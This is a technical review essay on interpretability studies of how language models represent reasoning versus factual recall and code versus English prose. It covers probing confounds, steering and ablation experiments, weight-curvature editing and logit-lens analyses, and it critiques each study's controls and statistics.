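Before the regression, the first number separates the two labels perfectly, with a boundary at 2. If the regression's only input is which benchmark a question came from, its best prediction is that benchmark's average. Subtracting that average leaves both groups with an average of (0, 0), and no straight line separates their residuals.

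The first number might represent deduction, in which case the model would make it large for any deductive problem from any source, or it might detect only the layout of benchmark A's questions. The residuals would be exactly those in the table in both cases, so we can't use the fall to chance to decide which is true.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves the general result. Linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. "Better" here means a lower expected loss for any convex loss function, including the one that Sahoo and colleagues' probes minimize. Their regression shrinks its predictions slightly, so it may have left a trace of the differences between the averages. Apart from that, including the benchmark among the predictors guaranteed the probes' result.

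Information about the label can also remain in a form that a linear probe can't use. In the table, the two residual numbers have the same sign for deduction and opposite signs for induction, so a classifier that multiplied them would make no mistakes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar warning about methods that equalize averages, so its tests include nonlinear classifiers.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that regressing out the benchmark may remove "genuine signal alongside format information", and they suggest regressing out only option count and response length. That would be an improvement, but response length isn't really a format feature. The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and response length depends on how the model approaches the problem. If deductive problems need longer solutions, regressing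 out length removes part of the signal the researchers are looking for.

Anyone who tries the milder regression should also fit it separately within each training set. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* reports that regressing out a confound can push accuracy below chance, and that repeating the regression in every cross-validation fold removes this bias. No regression can separate the kind of reasoning from the benchmark when the two coincide. Separating them requires different kinds of reasoning within one benchmark, and Sahoo and colleagues propose such a study using the question types in LogiQA. Hong and colleagues' data already allow a similar comparison between reasoning and recall, because both groups include questions from MMLU-Pro. Regressing out the dataset would preserve the difference between the MMLU-Pro questions in the two groups, but it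 would not remove the numerals that GPT-4o used to score them.

Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of answer options reached 33.3% accuracy, which they describe as evidence that option count is easy to exploit. That figure appears to be wrong. Two options always mean αNLI, so the classifier should get those 250 questions right. If it always answers "deduction" for the other 500, it will get 250 of them right, for a total of 500 out of 750, or about 67%. An accuracy of 33.3% would mean that the number of options was useless. The figure may be the share of questions with two options, or there may be a mistake in the code. In any case, option count can't fully explain the results, because a probe could still tell LogiQA from ARC-Challenge almost perfectly, and both have four options.

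They also compared each of the model's written answers with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, using last-layer activations to measure similarity, and found that 42.5% were closest to the intended one. Because this is not far above the 33.3% expected by chance, they infer that the model uses much the same strategy for everything. With several hundred answers, though, chance alone would rarely take the figure above 40%. The measure is also crude enough to miss real differences, and a difference in subject matter could produce the small agreement they found.

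The study shows that 100% accuracy is uninformative when the examples for each label come from a different benchmark. It does not settle whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction differently.

### Recall and deduction within one answer

One way to stop source and label from coinciding is to examine different parts of a single answer. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) may recall a formula in one sentence and do arithmetic in the next. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 500–700 correct solutions to mathematics and theorem questions for each combination of model and dataset. They had GPT-5 divide the solutions into steps and label each step with an operation. Their main analysis uses eight operations, including recall, deduction, arithmetic and breaking a problem into parts.

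They reduced the activations to seven dimensions that separate the labels well, then fitted a direction for each of the eight operations and tested it on held-out steps. They compared each direction with classifiers given only the words of the step or only its position in the solution. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the operations.

| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
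| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The text classifiers are imperfect here, and the activations add information in all three models. The Qwen3-8B directions also worked without refitting on two other benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (0.938) and MATH-500 (0.948). To test whether the procedure would find strong directions for any set of labels, Jeong and colleagues applied it to passages from a Harry Potter novel that GPT-5 had labeled by function, such as question or speculation. Averaged over layers, the AUROC was 0.551, compared with 0.936 for the reasoning operations with the same number of examples.

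They also tested the directions on steps whose words could mislead. They listed the most characteristic words for each operation, then selected held-out steps containing words typical of a different operation. The AUROC was still 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the selected steps can also contain words typical of their own operation, so their wording may have suggested both operations.

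Jeong and colleagues also compared each step with two others, one that used similar words but performed a different operation and one that used different words but performed the same operation. If the direction tracks the operation, the step's score should be closer to that of the step with the same operation. The median result matched this prediction for all eight operations, but the confidence intervals for recall, arithmetic and algebraic manipulation included zero. The test that controls most directly for wording is therefore inconclusive for recall, the operation that matters most for the reasoning–recall distinction.

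Common tokens such as "the", "of" and "is" appear in steps of every kind. Their activations were mostly mixed together in Qwen3-8B's early layers, whatever the operation, but separated along the operations' directions in the middle layers. The token's identity can't explain this separation. The surrounding words might, because attention brings information from them into the activation.

This also complicates the comparison in the table. The text classifiers saw only the words of one step, whereas the activations could draw on the whole problem and everything the model had written so far. When Jeong and colleagues prevented the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, its score for the correct operation fell. They take this to mean that operations depend on the preceding reasoning. It also means that the activations had access to useful text that the classifiers lacked.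 A classifier that also received those 30 tokens might close some or all of the gap of 0.04 to 0.10, so the gap is hard to interpret until someone trains one.

Two smaller weaknesses don't seem large enough to produce the results. GPT-5's label matched the majority of human annotators for 64 of the 84 steps they checked, and for Qwen3-8B, 14 of 608 questions had solutions in both the training and test sets.

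A more basic limit is that GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text. A step counts as recall if it states a formula that the problem didn't supply, regardless of how the model produced it. The directions also worked almost as well on steps with factual errors (0.955) as on sound steps from the same failed solutions (0.971). They seem to track what kind of step a model is writing, whether or not the step is correct.

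### Reasoning styles in uniform prose

*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to hold both topic and format constant. The author told Llama 3.2 3B to explain each simple topic, such as why the sky is blue, in five styles: linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive and dialectical. The instructions required ordinary paragraphs for every style. The author tested the classifier on topics that were not in its training data.

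The classifier used many measurements of the model's internal state, including its next-token probabilities, its attention patterns, and the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. It identified the style about 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The texts differed enough in wording that a TF-IDF classifier using only the finished text reached 68%, which makes the 70% result less impressive. The TF-IDF classifier identified 95% of the contrastive texts, mostly from phrases such as "in contrast", while the classifier using internal measurements identified 60%.

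The author puts more weight on the Socratic style. The internal measurements identified about 65% of Socratic texts, compared with 45% for TF-IDF and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the finished text. Claude labeled 12 of 18 Socratic texts as linear. If the other percentages refer to the same 18 texts, the internal measurements beat TF-IDF by about four texts, which could easily be luck.

In a later comparison, the author trained a small neural network to pull texts of the same style together, then tested it on new topics. It reached 78% with internal measurements, 48% with sentence embeddings and 14% with TF-IDF. The TF-IDF version had evidently memorized its training texts, since it scored 86 points higher on them than on new ones, where it did worse than guessing. A simpler classifier had got 68% from the same kind of word counts, so the words did contain information about style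 that this network didn't learn. The low TF-IDF score is therefore weak support for the author's view that the comparison confirms that internal state and text carry different information.

The classifier might have been detecting the instruction to be Socratic, which remains in the model's context while it writes. One experiment tested this by giving the model a Socratic instruction followed by a request for linear prose. The model wrote linear prose, and the classifier could not distinguish the results from ordinary linear texts, so the internal measurements apparently don't just reflect the first instruction. But because the text itself was linear, the experiment can't separate how the model was working from what it was writing.

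Even if the result holds up in a larger study, it wouldn't be evidence that each style of reasoning has its own direction. Linear projections of the measurements failed to group the texts by style, and adding features from the residual stream made the results worse.

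## Interventions on reasoning and recall

A probe can recover information that a model never uses. To find out whether a reasoning–recall direction affects a model's answers, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Other experiments disable attention heads, neurons, layers or parts of the weights.

### What steering and ablation add to a probe

Steering adds αr to an activation, where r is a direction and α sets the strength, while ablation removes the activation's component along r. If r is the difference between two means, α gives the size of the shift relative to the distance between them. In the earlier two-number example, reasoning questions averaged (4, 3) and recall questions (0, 0), so r is (4, 3), with length 5. With α = 1, steering raises every question's score by 5, the distance from the average recall question to the average reasoning question.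 With α = 0.05, it raises the score by only 0.25.

Successful steering shows that changing activations along a direction is enough to change a model's answers, whereas a probe shows only that activations for reasoning and recall questions differ along that direction. But steering can work even if the model doesn't normally rely on the direction, because strong steering can produce activations that no real text would. Ablating the direction is a better test of reliance. If the model does worse without it, the model was probably using something along that direction.

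But ablation sets every score to zero, which isn't necessarily neutral. In the example, the average recall question already scores zero, so ablation doesn't change it, but gives every reasoning question the score of a typical recall question. If the model then got worse at reasoning but not at recall, the choice of zero could be the reason. Setting every score to the midpoint, 2.5, would move both groups' averages the same distance.

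### Steering toward reasoning or toward recall

Hong and colleagues define both operations but report results only for steering. They multiplied the reasoning–recall direction by α and added it to every token of a question at one layer, with α positive for reasoning benchmarks and negative for recall benchmarks. They tried values of α in steps of 0.05 on validation questions, then used the best one on the test questions. The table shows accuracy before and after steering, in percent.

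| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning half | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K (reasoning) | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM (reasoning) | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, recall half | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
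| PopQA (recall) | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval humanities (recall) | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons and fell in none, but the gains varied widely. Gemma gained 15.5 points on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro. Mistral gained 1.1 points on GSM8K, or about 15 of the roughly 1,300 test questions, and nothing on MGSM.

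The size of the gain depends more on the benchmark than on whether its questions require reasoning or recall. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose by 7.7 points on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro and 7.8 points on the recall half, but by 1.3 to 2.7 points on each of the other benchmarks. Perhaps accuracy on MMLU-Pro is easier to raise. The models had 200 tokens to answer, for example, so any change that made them reach an answer sooner could raise accuracy on both halves.

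The absence of losses is also less impressive because Hong and colleagues could choose a very weak push wherever a strong one did harm, while the unsteered model had no setting to tune. A fair comparison would tune the strength of an unrelated direction in the same way. They also used each question's label to decide which way to steer. That is reasonable for testing a prediction, because they fixed the sign in advance, but the method as it stands needs labeled questions.

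Their best evidence comes from varying α in both directions on GSM8K, the recall half of MMLU-Pro, and GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and fills in each one 50 times with different numbers and other details. As α rose from zero, all four models got better at both sets of math problems. As it fell below zero, they got worse at GSM-Symbolic and steadily better at the recall questions. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to have these opposite effects in four models, so the direction probably influences something that helps with one kind of question and hurts with the other.

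The direction that Hong and colleagues steered in Llama could represent something as simple as a tendency to calculate. That tendency would help with word problems but interfere with recalling facts, as it did when Llama answered a question about a sound wave by doing a needless calculation. After they steered it toward recall, Llama correctly answered that the speed of sound doesn't depend on the frequency.

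They make a stronger claim, that the direction shifts a model between applying general rules and relying on memorized examples. In support, they report that negative steering reduced accuracy less on GSM8K than on GSM-Symbolic, and that GSM8K accuracy rose slightly at α = −0.05. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K problems in training and could answer some from memory. But accuracy might also fall more on GSM-Symbolic because its problems are harder. OLMo 2's training data are public, so researchers could look for GSM8K problems in them and test whether steering affects accuracy on those problems differently from the rest.

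Hong and colleagues collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions on which Llama's projection contradicted the label, steered the model toward the label, and saw accuracy rise from 0 to 0.21. This result is almost uninformative. They had included only questions that Llama got wrong, so accuracy could not fall. The questions have ten answer options, so random guessing would get about 18 right, compared with about 39 under steering. To interpret the increase, we would need to know how many of these answers an unrelated disturbance would fix, and how many previously correct answers the same steering would spoil.

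### Random directions as a control

The first of these comparisons is a random-direction control. The researcher draws a random vector, rescales it to the steering vector's length, and adds it at the same layer. If the answers improve just as much, the improvement doesn't depend on the steering vector's direction. Hong and colleagues don't report this control in their paper or its appendix.

Sahoo and colleagues did compare their steering with random directions. They computed directions between the average activations for deduction, induction and abduction in Qwen3-14B, then used them to steer the model on at most 15 questions that it had previously answered incorrectly. The model then answered 40.0% correctly, or six of 15. With 20 random directions, it averaged 31.7%, or 4.75 questions. That figure doesn't carry over to Hong and colleagues' 184 questions, which have more answer options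 and were given to a weaker model, but it shows that a starting accuracy of zero can make steering look more effective than it is.

Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the real one. To get a p-value, Sahoo and colleagues added one to both counts:

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

If the real direction were no different from a random one, a result this good would occur about 29% of the time. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a direction that beat all of them would only just pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With 99 random directions, the minimum would be 0.01.

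Sahoo and colleagues say the result confirms that the directions have no causal link to the type of reasoning. But the difference is about one question, and an experiment this small would detect only a very large effect. They also steered at the greatest strength that kept the output coherent. When they added two random directions at once, which made the combined push only about 1.4 times as strong, coherence collapsed every time. At a strength so close to collapse, general damage may hide the effect of a particular direction.

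Random directions are also a lenient control. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, such as Qwen3-14B's, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, so a random push typically changes the score along the real direction by only about 1.4% as much as a real push of the same length. It controls for little besides the size of the disturbance. The difference between a model's average activations on news reports and on recipes might affect its answers more than a random vector does, simply because real activations vary that way. The evidence for a direction would be more convincing if it also affected answers more than several differences of this kind.

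### A readable direction that does not steer

Even with good controls, a direction that separates two operations may not let a researcher switch between them. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct problems of the form (a ± b) × c and computed the direction between its activations for addition and subtraction. The two sets of activations were easy to tell apart. If this direction controlled the calculation, pushing the activations for (7 + 2) × 3 toward subtraction should change the answer from 27 to 15.

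The model never gave the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. Quirke got the same result for problems of the form (a ± b) + c. The 95% confidence interval runs up to 10.9%, so the direction could still work occasionally. The experiment also included a check that the push was strong enough to affect the output without ruining answers that should have stayed the same. But for the multiplication problems, the push had a strong effect only one way, so half of that test is weak.

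Quirke took the average activation for a task from worked examples and added it to prompts that left the task unclear. The model then made the intended comparison 80.0% of the time, up from 26.7%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A written minus sign is also an explicit instruction, so the failure of steering between plus and minus might not extend to prompts where the operation is ambiguous. Hong and colleagues' steering may have had more success partly because it did not have to overcome such an instruction.

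Quirke found a similar gap in attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part that move information between tokens. In Qwen, disabling five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of problem. Restoring the most important head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, which could mean that this head represents the operation.

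Quirke copied one attention head's activations from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But copying them from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.338, so the head evidently carries something general about the prompt. Without the second comparison, the first result would have looked like a transfer of addition. None of the attention heads tested this way in three models passed every test.

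### Which layers, heads and neurons matter

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* that disabling one set of components damages recall but not reasoning, and disabling another set does the reverse. This pattern is good evidence that a model uses partly different machinery for the two, because a general loss of ability would damage both. They compared activity in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's layers, attention heads and neurons on 30 recall and 30 reasoning questions, selected the components that responded differently, and zeroed or replaced their activations.

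| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

The random components serve the same purpose as random directions, and ablating the targeted components did far more damage than ablating the random ones. But 15% of 30 questions is only four or five. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the 2% changes are too small to come from a single run and are presumably averages over several.

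The questions also differ in length and subject matter, not only in whether they require reasoning. The recall example, "What is the capital of France?", has six words. Its reasoning counterpart has 17. It states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, which a model could answer from memory. Other reasoning questions are puzzles that require working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. Given such large differences, it isn't surprising that Fartale and colleagues found that 74% of attention heads and about a third of neurons responded more strongly to one group of questions. Many of these components may be responding to length or subject matter.

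They conclude that early and middle layers mainly support recall and deeper layers reasoning. Their own cross-validated results fit this poorly:

| Type | Layers (of 28) |
|---|---|
| Recall | 3–6, 8–15, 17, 19, 25 |
| Reasoning | 1, 2, 18 |

The claim about depth has little support. Two of the three reasoning layers come before every recall layer. The abstract also claims a consistent pattern across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but all the reported analysis uses one Qwen model, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The ablation experiment is interesting enough to repeat with more questions.

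### Several routes to one fact

Factual recall may not depend on a single location that an ablation could remove. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for sets of layers that are just enough for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to retrieve a fact, for example to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". Removing any layer from such a set would lose the answer. One fact can have several of these sets, of different sizes.

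The method first finds the layer at which the model can stop processing the name. The researchers copy the name's activations at one layer into all later layers, so those layers add nothing. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the end point.

Hochman and colleagues then look for layers to skip before that point. They take the name's initial vectors, which no layer has processed yet, and insert them into a later layer. The skipped layers receive activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the model answers "English". If the model still answers "German", it didn't need to process Merkel's name in the skipped layers. In their illustration, a jump to layer 5 fails but a jump to layer 4 succeeds. The next successful jump goes from the output of layer 4 to layer 8. They repeat this to build the whole path.

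For most of the facts Hochman and colleagues tested, the path ended in the early or middle layers, included more than one layer, and often skipped layers in between. When they allowed paths to continue past the original end point, they usually found at least one longer path through deeper layers that also produced the right answer.

A model that can use these alternative paths under intervention may never use them when it answers normally. But they make ablations harder to interpret, because recall can survive when a researcher disables the path the model normally uses and another takes over. This could be one reason that disabling Fartale and colleagues' recall components reduced recall by only 15%. Two models that store the same fact in the same layers could also respond differently to the same ablation because one has a better backup.

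### Memorized text, facts and arithmetic in the weights

Another way to separate memorization from reasoning is to edit the model's weights and then run it normally. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) do this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, without labeling questions as reasoning or recall. For language models, they define memorization as reciting training text word for word.

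The method uses the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized text, some directions have high curvature because a small change is enough to stop the model from reciting the text correctly. Averaging over many texts makes these directions look flatter than the ones that all the texts share. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in 1,000 and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1.

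Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature in OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each vⱼ is a main direction of the activations that enter the matrix, and μⱼ is their average squared size along it. Each uᵢ is a main direction of the gradients at the matrix's output, which indicate how the loss would respond to a change there, and λᵢ is their average squared size along uᵢ. The estimated curvature for a component is λᵢμⱼ, so it is high when texts often activate the component and the model's predictions are sensitive to its output. In the feed-forward parts of layers 23 to 25, the researchers kept the components with the highest estimated curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

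After the edit, the model could recite 3.4% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, down from 99.9%. General prediction got somewhat worse, with perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) rising from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities declined by very different amounts.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
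| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The model could still find answers in a passage, so the edit seems to have damaged access to stored facts more than the ability to answer questions. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original on questions about who runs a company, but barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city.

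The edit affected arithmetic much as it affected recall. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on the computer science part barely changed (26.1% before, 26.3% after). The model also got much worse at adding and subtracting two-digit numbers, which takes very few steps, so errors building up over long solutions are unlikely to be the only cause.

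Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized many arithmetic problems, or that it may compute the answers using weight directions that little else depends on. Their edit would remove both the memorized answers and these directions, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

Hong and colleagues used GSM8K as a standard example of reasoning, and GPT-4o's instructions added points for numbers and calculations. In the curvature ordering, however, mathematics falls below factual recall, and logical tasks survive best. This is a problem for any simple division between reasoning and recall. The two methods may detect different things. A direction fitted to questions can mark a problem as requiring calculation, even if the model later retrieves the answer to 12 × 12 from narrowly used weights.

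The evidence for this ordering is limited to one family of language models and to layers chosen because editing them suppressed memorized text. Some tasks may also tolerate errors better than others. A wrong digit makes the answer to a sum wrong, but in a Boolean reasoning example from Merullo and colleagues, the edited model evaluates part of the expression incorrectly and reaches the right answer by luck, so the edit appears to improve its reasoning.

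### What survives when a model loses its word-related directions

An Anthropic paper from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tests a different group of directions. Each is associated with a word the model might say later, not necessarily next. At every token, across a range of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten most active of these directions. They excluded directions for words the model was likely to produce next, to avoid simply blocking its answer.

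| Little affected, even by the heaviest ablation | Badly affected |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Questions that combine two facts |
| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Translating, summarizing and writing sonnets |

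On the tasks in the right-hand column, Sonnet 4.5 scored well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the researchers had not modified. On grade-school math, Sonnet 4.5 did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to give the answer directly, probably because it could read intermediate results in its own text and had less need to hold them internally.

The ablation doesn't affect only reasoning or only recall here either. It badly impairs combining two facts, which is a reasoning task, but also performance on TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall. Anthropic's summary of the research says a model can still recall simple facts without these representations, which fits the multiple-choice results better than the trivia results. This may be because MMLU supplies the possible answers, while TriviaQA requires the model to produce one. Asking the same questions in both formats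 would show whether the ablation impairs recall itself or the model's ability to give the answer in a particular format.

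## Code and prose read layer by layer and neuron by neuron

Researchers have mostly used two methods to compare how language models represent code and prose. They decode a middle layer's activations into words, or they look for neurons that are active on one kind of text but not on another.

### The logit lens on one line of code

To choose the next token, a model multiplies its last activation by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

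The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with an activation from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

probabilities = softmax(U × normalize(h))

Here h is the middle-layer activation, U is the unembedding matrix, and the normalization is the one the model applies after its last layer. The calculation is possible because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so activations have the same number of dimensions at every layer.

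Suppose a toy model without normalization has read `x = [1.0, 2.0,` and should continue with 3. Its activations have two numbers each, and its vocabulary has three tokens. The activation at the last comma is (1.5, 0.5) after a middle layer and (0.5, 2) after the last layer. The middle-layer score for "and" is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3.

| Token | Row of U | Middle layer: score, probability | Last layer: score, probability |
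|---|---|---|---|
| and | (2, 0) | 3, 74% | 1, 5% |
| or | (1, 0) | 1.5, 16% | 0.5, 3% |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 1, 10% | 4, 93% |

Halfway through the layers, the most probable token is "and". Python doesn't allow it there, but an English writer might well put it before the last item in a list. The later layers replace "and" with 3.

### English words in the middle of Python

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in Llama 2. They propose that a model's middle layers represent different languages, code, arithmetic and images in one shared space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. If one language dominates the training data, they expect its words to be readable in that space.

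For code, they examined 6,923 commas in Python lists from MBPP. In the middle layers, the activation at the comma was closer to "and" than to the token that came next, and in the final layers this reversed. "And" also scored higher than "or" and "not", which are sensible baselines because all three are Python keywords as well as English words. But in English "and" often follows a comma of any kind, so the result may partly reflect commas in general rather than lists.

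They also looked at 540 function arguments. A programmer who calls `range(start, end)` replaces the names "start" and "end" with values. Just before Llama 2 predicted an argument, its early and middle layers were closer to the argument's name, and only its final layers were closer to the value.

Neither test compares code with English text that means the same thing. Wu and colleagues compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations and found that translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. For code, they report that the match between a function and its description was often too abstract and inexact to show up as similar activations. Their evidence that English words can be read from a model's activations while it processes Python is therefore stronger than their evidence that code and prose share a representation space.

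For arithmetic, they could compare exact translations, such as "5+3" and "five plus three". These had similar activations, as they would in any model that gave "5" and "five" similar vectors. "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", which has the same value, than to expressions with different values. This may simply be because expressions with the same value had closer first numbers. The second number in each expression had only one digit, so the first numbers of two sums with the same value differ by at most eight, while those of sums with different values can be as far apart as 5 and 90. A comparison with sums whose values differ by only one or two would be fairer.

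### Using English words to change code and sums

Wu and colleagues also intervened on the activations. In Python, `range(5)` and `range(0, 5)` produce the same numbers, but only the second includes the start value. The researchers subtracted the unembedding vector for "end" from the one for "start". In 159 calls of the shorter kind, they added a multiple of the difference to Llama 2's layer 17 activation at the opening parenthesis. The model then wrote the longer form in up to 67% of cases, depending on the multiple.

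This is good evidence that the model uses something like the meaning of "start". One would expect adding a word's vector to make the model more likely to write that word, but here it wrote "0", the value a start argument should have. The rate for an unrelated pair of words, such as "red" and "blue", would show how much of the effect depends on the meaning.

In the arithmetic experiment, models had to complete equations such as "4=1+". The researchers used activations from English sentences to push the activation at the plus sign from "three" toward "two". In more than 90% of 846 equations, the models wrote the smaller number and then corrected the sum, as in "4=1+2+1". The change from 3 to 2 supports a shared representation of numbers in words and digits. The correction adds less evidence, because a model given "4=1+2" would probably continue with "+1" regardless of how the 2 was produced.

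### English as an intermediate language

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to translation between programming languages. They gave CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B four short examples of translated code, then a program to translate. The programs came in seven languages, giving 42 translation directions.

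In one case, CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots, as in `0..10`. Reading its middle layers gave words such as "interval", "range", "until" and "ten". These words describe what the dots mean, though none is a keyword in Java or Rust.

To measure this across all the translations, Kargaran and colleagues checked the ten most probable tokens at each position and layer against an English dictionary and keyword lists from 22 programming languages. English words and programming keywords both had almost no probability in the first half of the layers. Their probability rose sharply from about layer 15, overtook that of the correct tokens, and fell again near the end. English scored highest, followed by all the programming languages together. Among individual programming languages, the target language came first, followed by others such as C++ and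 C#.

The ranking depends heavily on the word lists. An English dictionary has far more entries than any list of keywords, so an arbitrary token is more likely to count as English. C++ and C# also have some of the longest keyword lists. Words such as "if", "for" and "return" count as both English and code, so they can't show which the model is using. The Rust example is more persuasive than the totals because its words fit the meaning of the code.

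### When different methods disagree

A more basic objection is that the logit lens may favor English regardless of what the model is doing. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared three ways of identifying the language a model uses internally on the same activations, across up to 12 models and 27 human languages.

| Method | How it assigns a language | Typical result |
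|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Decodes the activation directly | More English |
| Tuned lens | First applies a linear map trained to predict the last layer's activation | More of the language in the task |
| Geometric method | Fits a cloud of points for each language and finds the likeliest cloud | More of the language in the task |

The gap was especially clear in Llama 3.1. In the third quarter of its layers, the logit lens still showed a lot of English, while the geometric method already favored the language of the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues also followed two models through training and found that agreement between the geometric method and a decoding method about which language was present stayed low from the first checkpoint to the last.

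Each method could bias the result. The unembedding matrix only has to work on the last layer, so it may give misleading results on earlier ones. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it could miss an English stage in the middle layers. The geometric method is fitted to activations recorded while the model reads each language, so it may detect the language of the input even if the model is no longer working in that language. Nobody knows which language the model uses internally, if any, so comparing the methods can't establish which one is right.

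Wu and colleagues found that BLOOM, a model trained on a fairly balanced mixture of languages, had similar middle-layer activations for English and Chinese versions of the same text. But when they applied the logit lens, the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. A model can apparently represent two texts alike even when the logit lens doesn't convert that representation into readable words.

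Bayazit and colleagues did not test code or mathematics, so their results apply to code only by analogy. The results give no reason to doubt that English words are readable in the middle layers of the Llama models when the models process code. But they weaken the further claim that the models translate code into English internally, because a different method might have found code in the same activations. This objection affects the `range` experiment less, because that experiment changed what the model wrote and did not depend on how a middle layer was decoded.

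### Neurons for English and neurons for code

Kargaran and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to English or to one of 11 programming languages. They fed the models Wikipedia articles and code from GitHub, and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. They then rescaled the 12 rates for each neuron to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is low if a neuron is active mainly in one or two languages and high if its activity is spread evenly.

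| Hypothetical neuron | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Active only in Python | 0 |
| Equally active in all 11 programming languages, silent in English | 2.40 |
| Equally active in all 12 languages | 2.48 |

A neuron like the one in the middle row would be an excellent marker of code, but its entropy is close to the maximum, so this method would reject it. The study can therefore find neurons for English or for Python, but not for code in general.

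With the default settings, Kargaran and colleagues selected about 400 neurons per language and set their activations to zero. This raised perplexity more in the language the neurons were selected for than in the others. When they disabled more neurons in Llama 3.1, the difference grew for most languages but stayed small for some, including Java and C#. In CodeLlama, only the English neurons clearly affected their own language more than the others. They suggest that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons, perhaps because the model was trained further, mainly on code.

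CodeLlama seems to separate English from code more than one programming language from another. But all the English texts came from Wikipedia and all the code came from GitHub, so some "English" neurons might respond to encyclopedia topics, such as biographies or places. These neurons would respond as little to an English software manual as to a Python program. Testing them on English programming tutorials would help separate the effect of language from that of subject.
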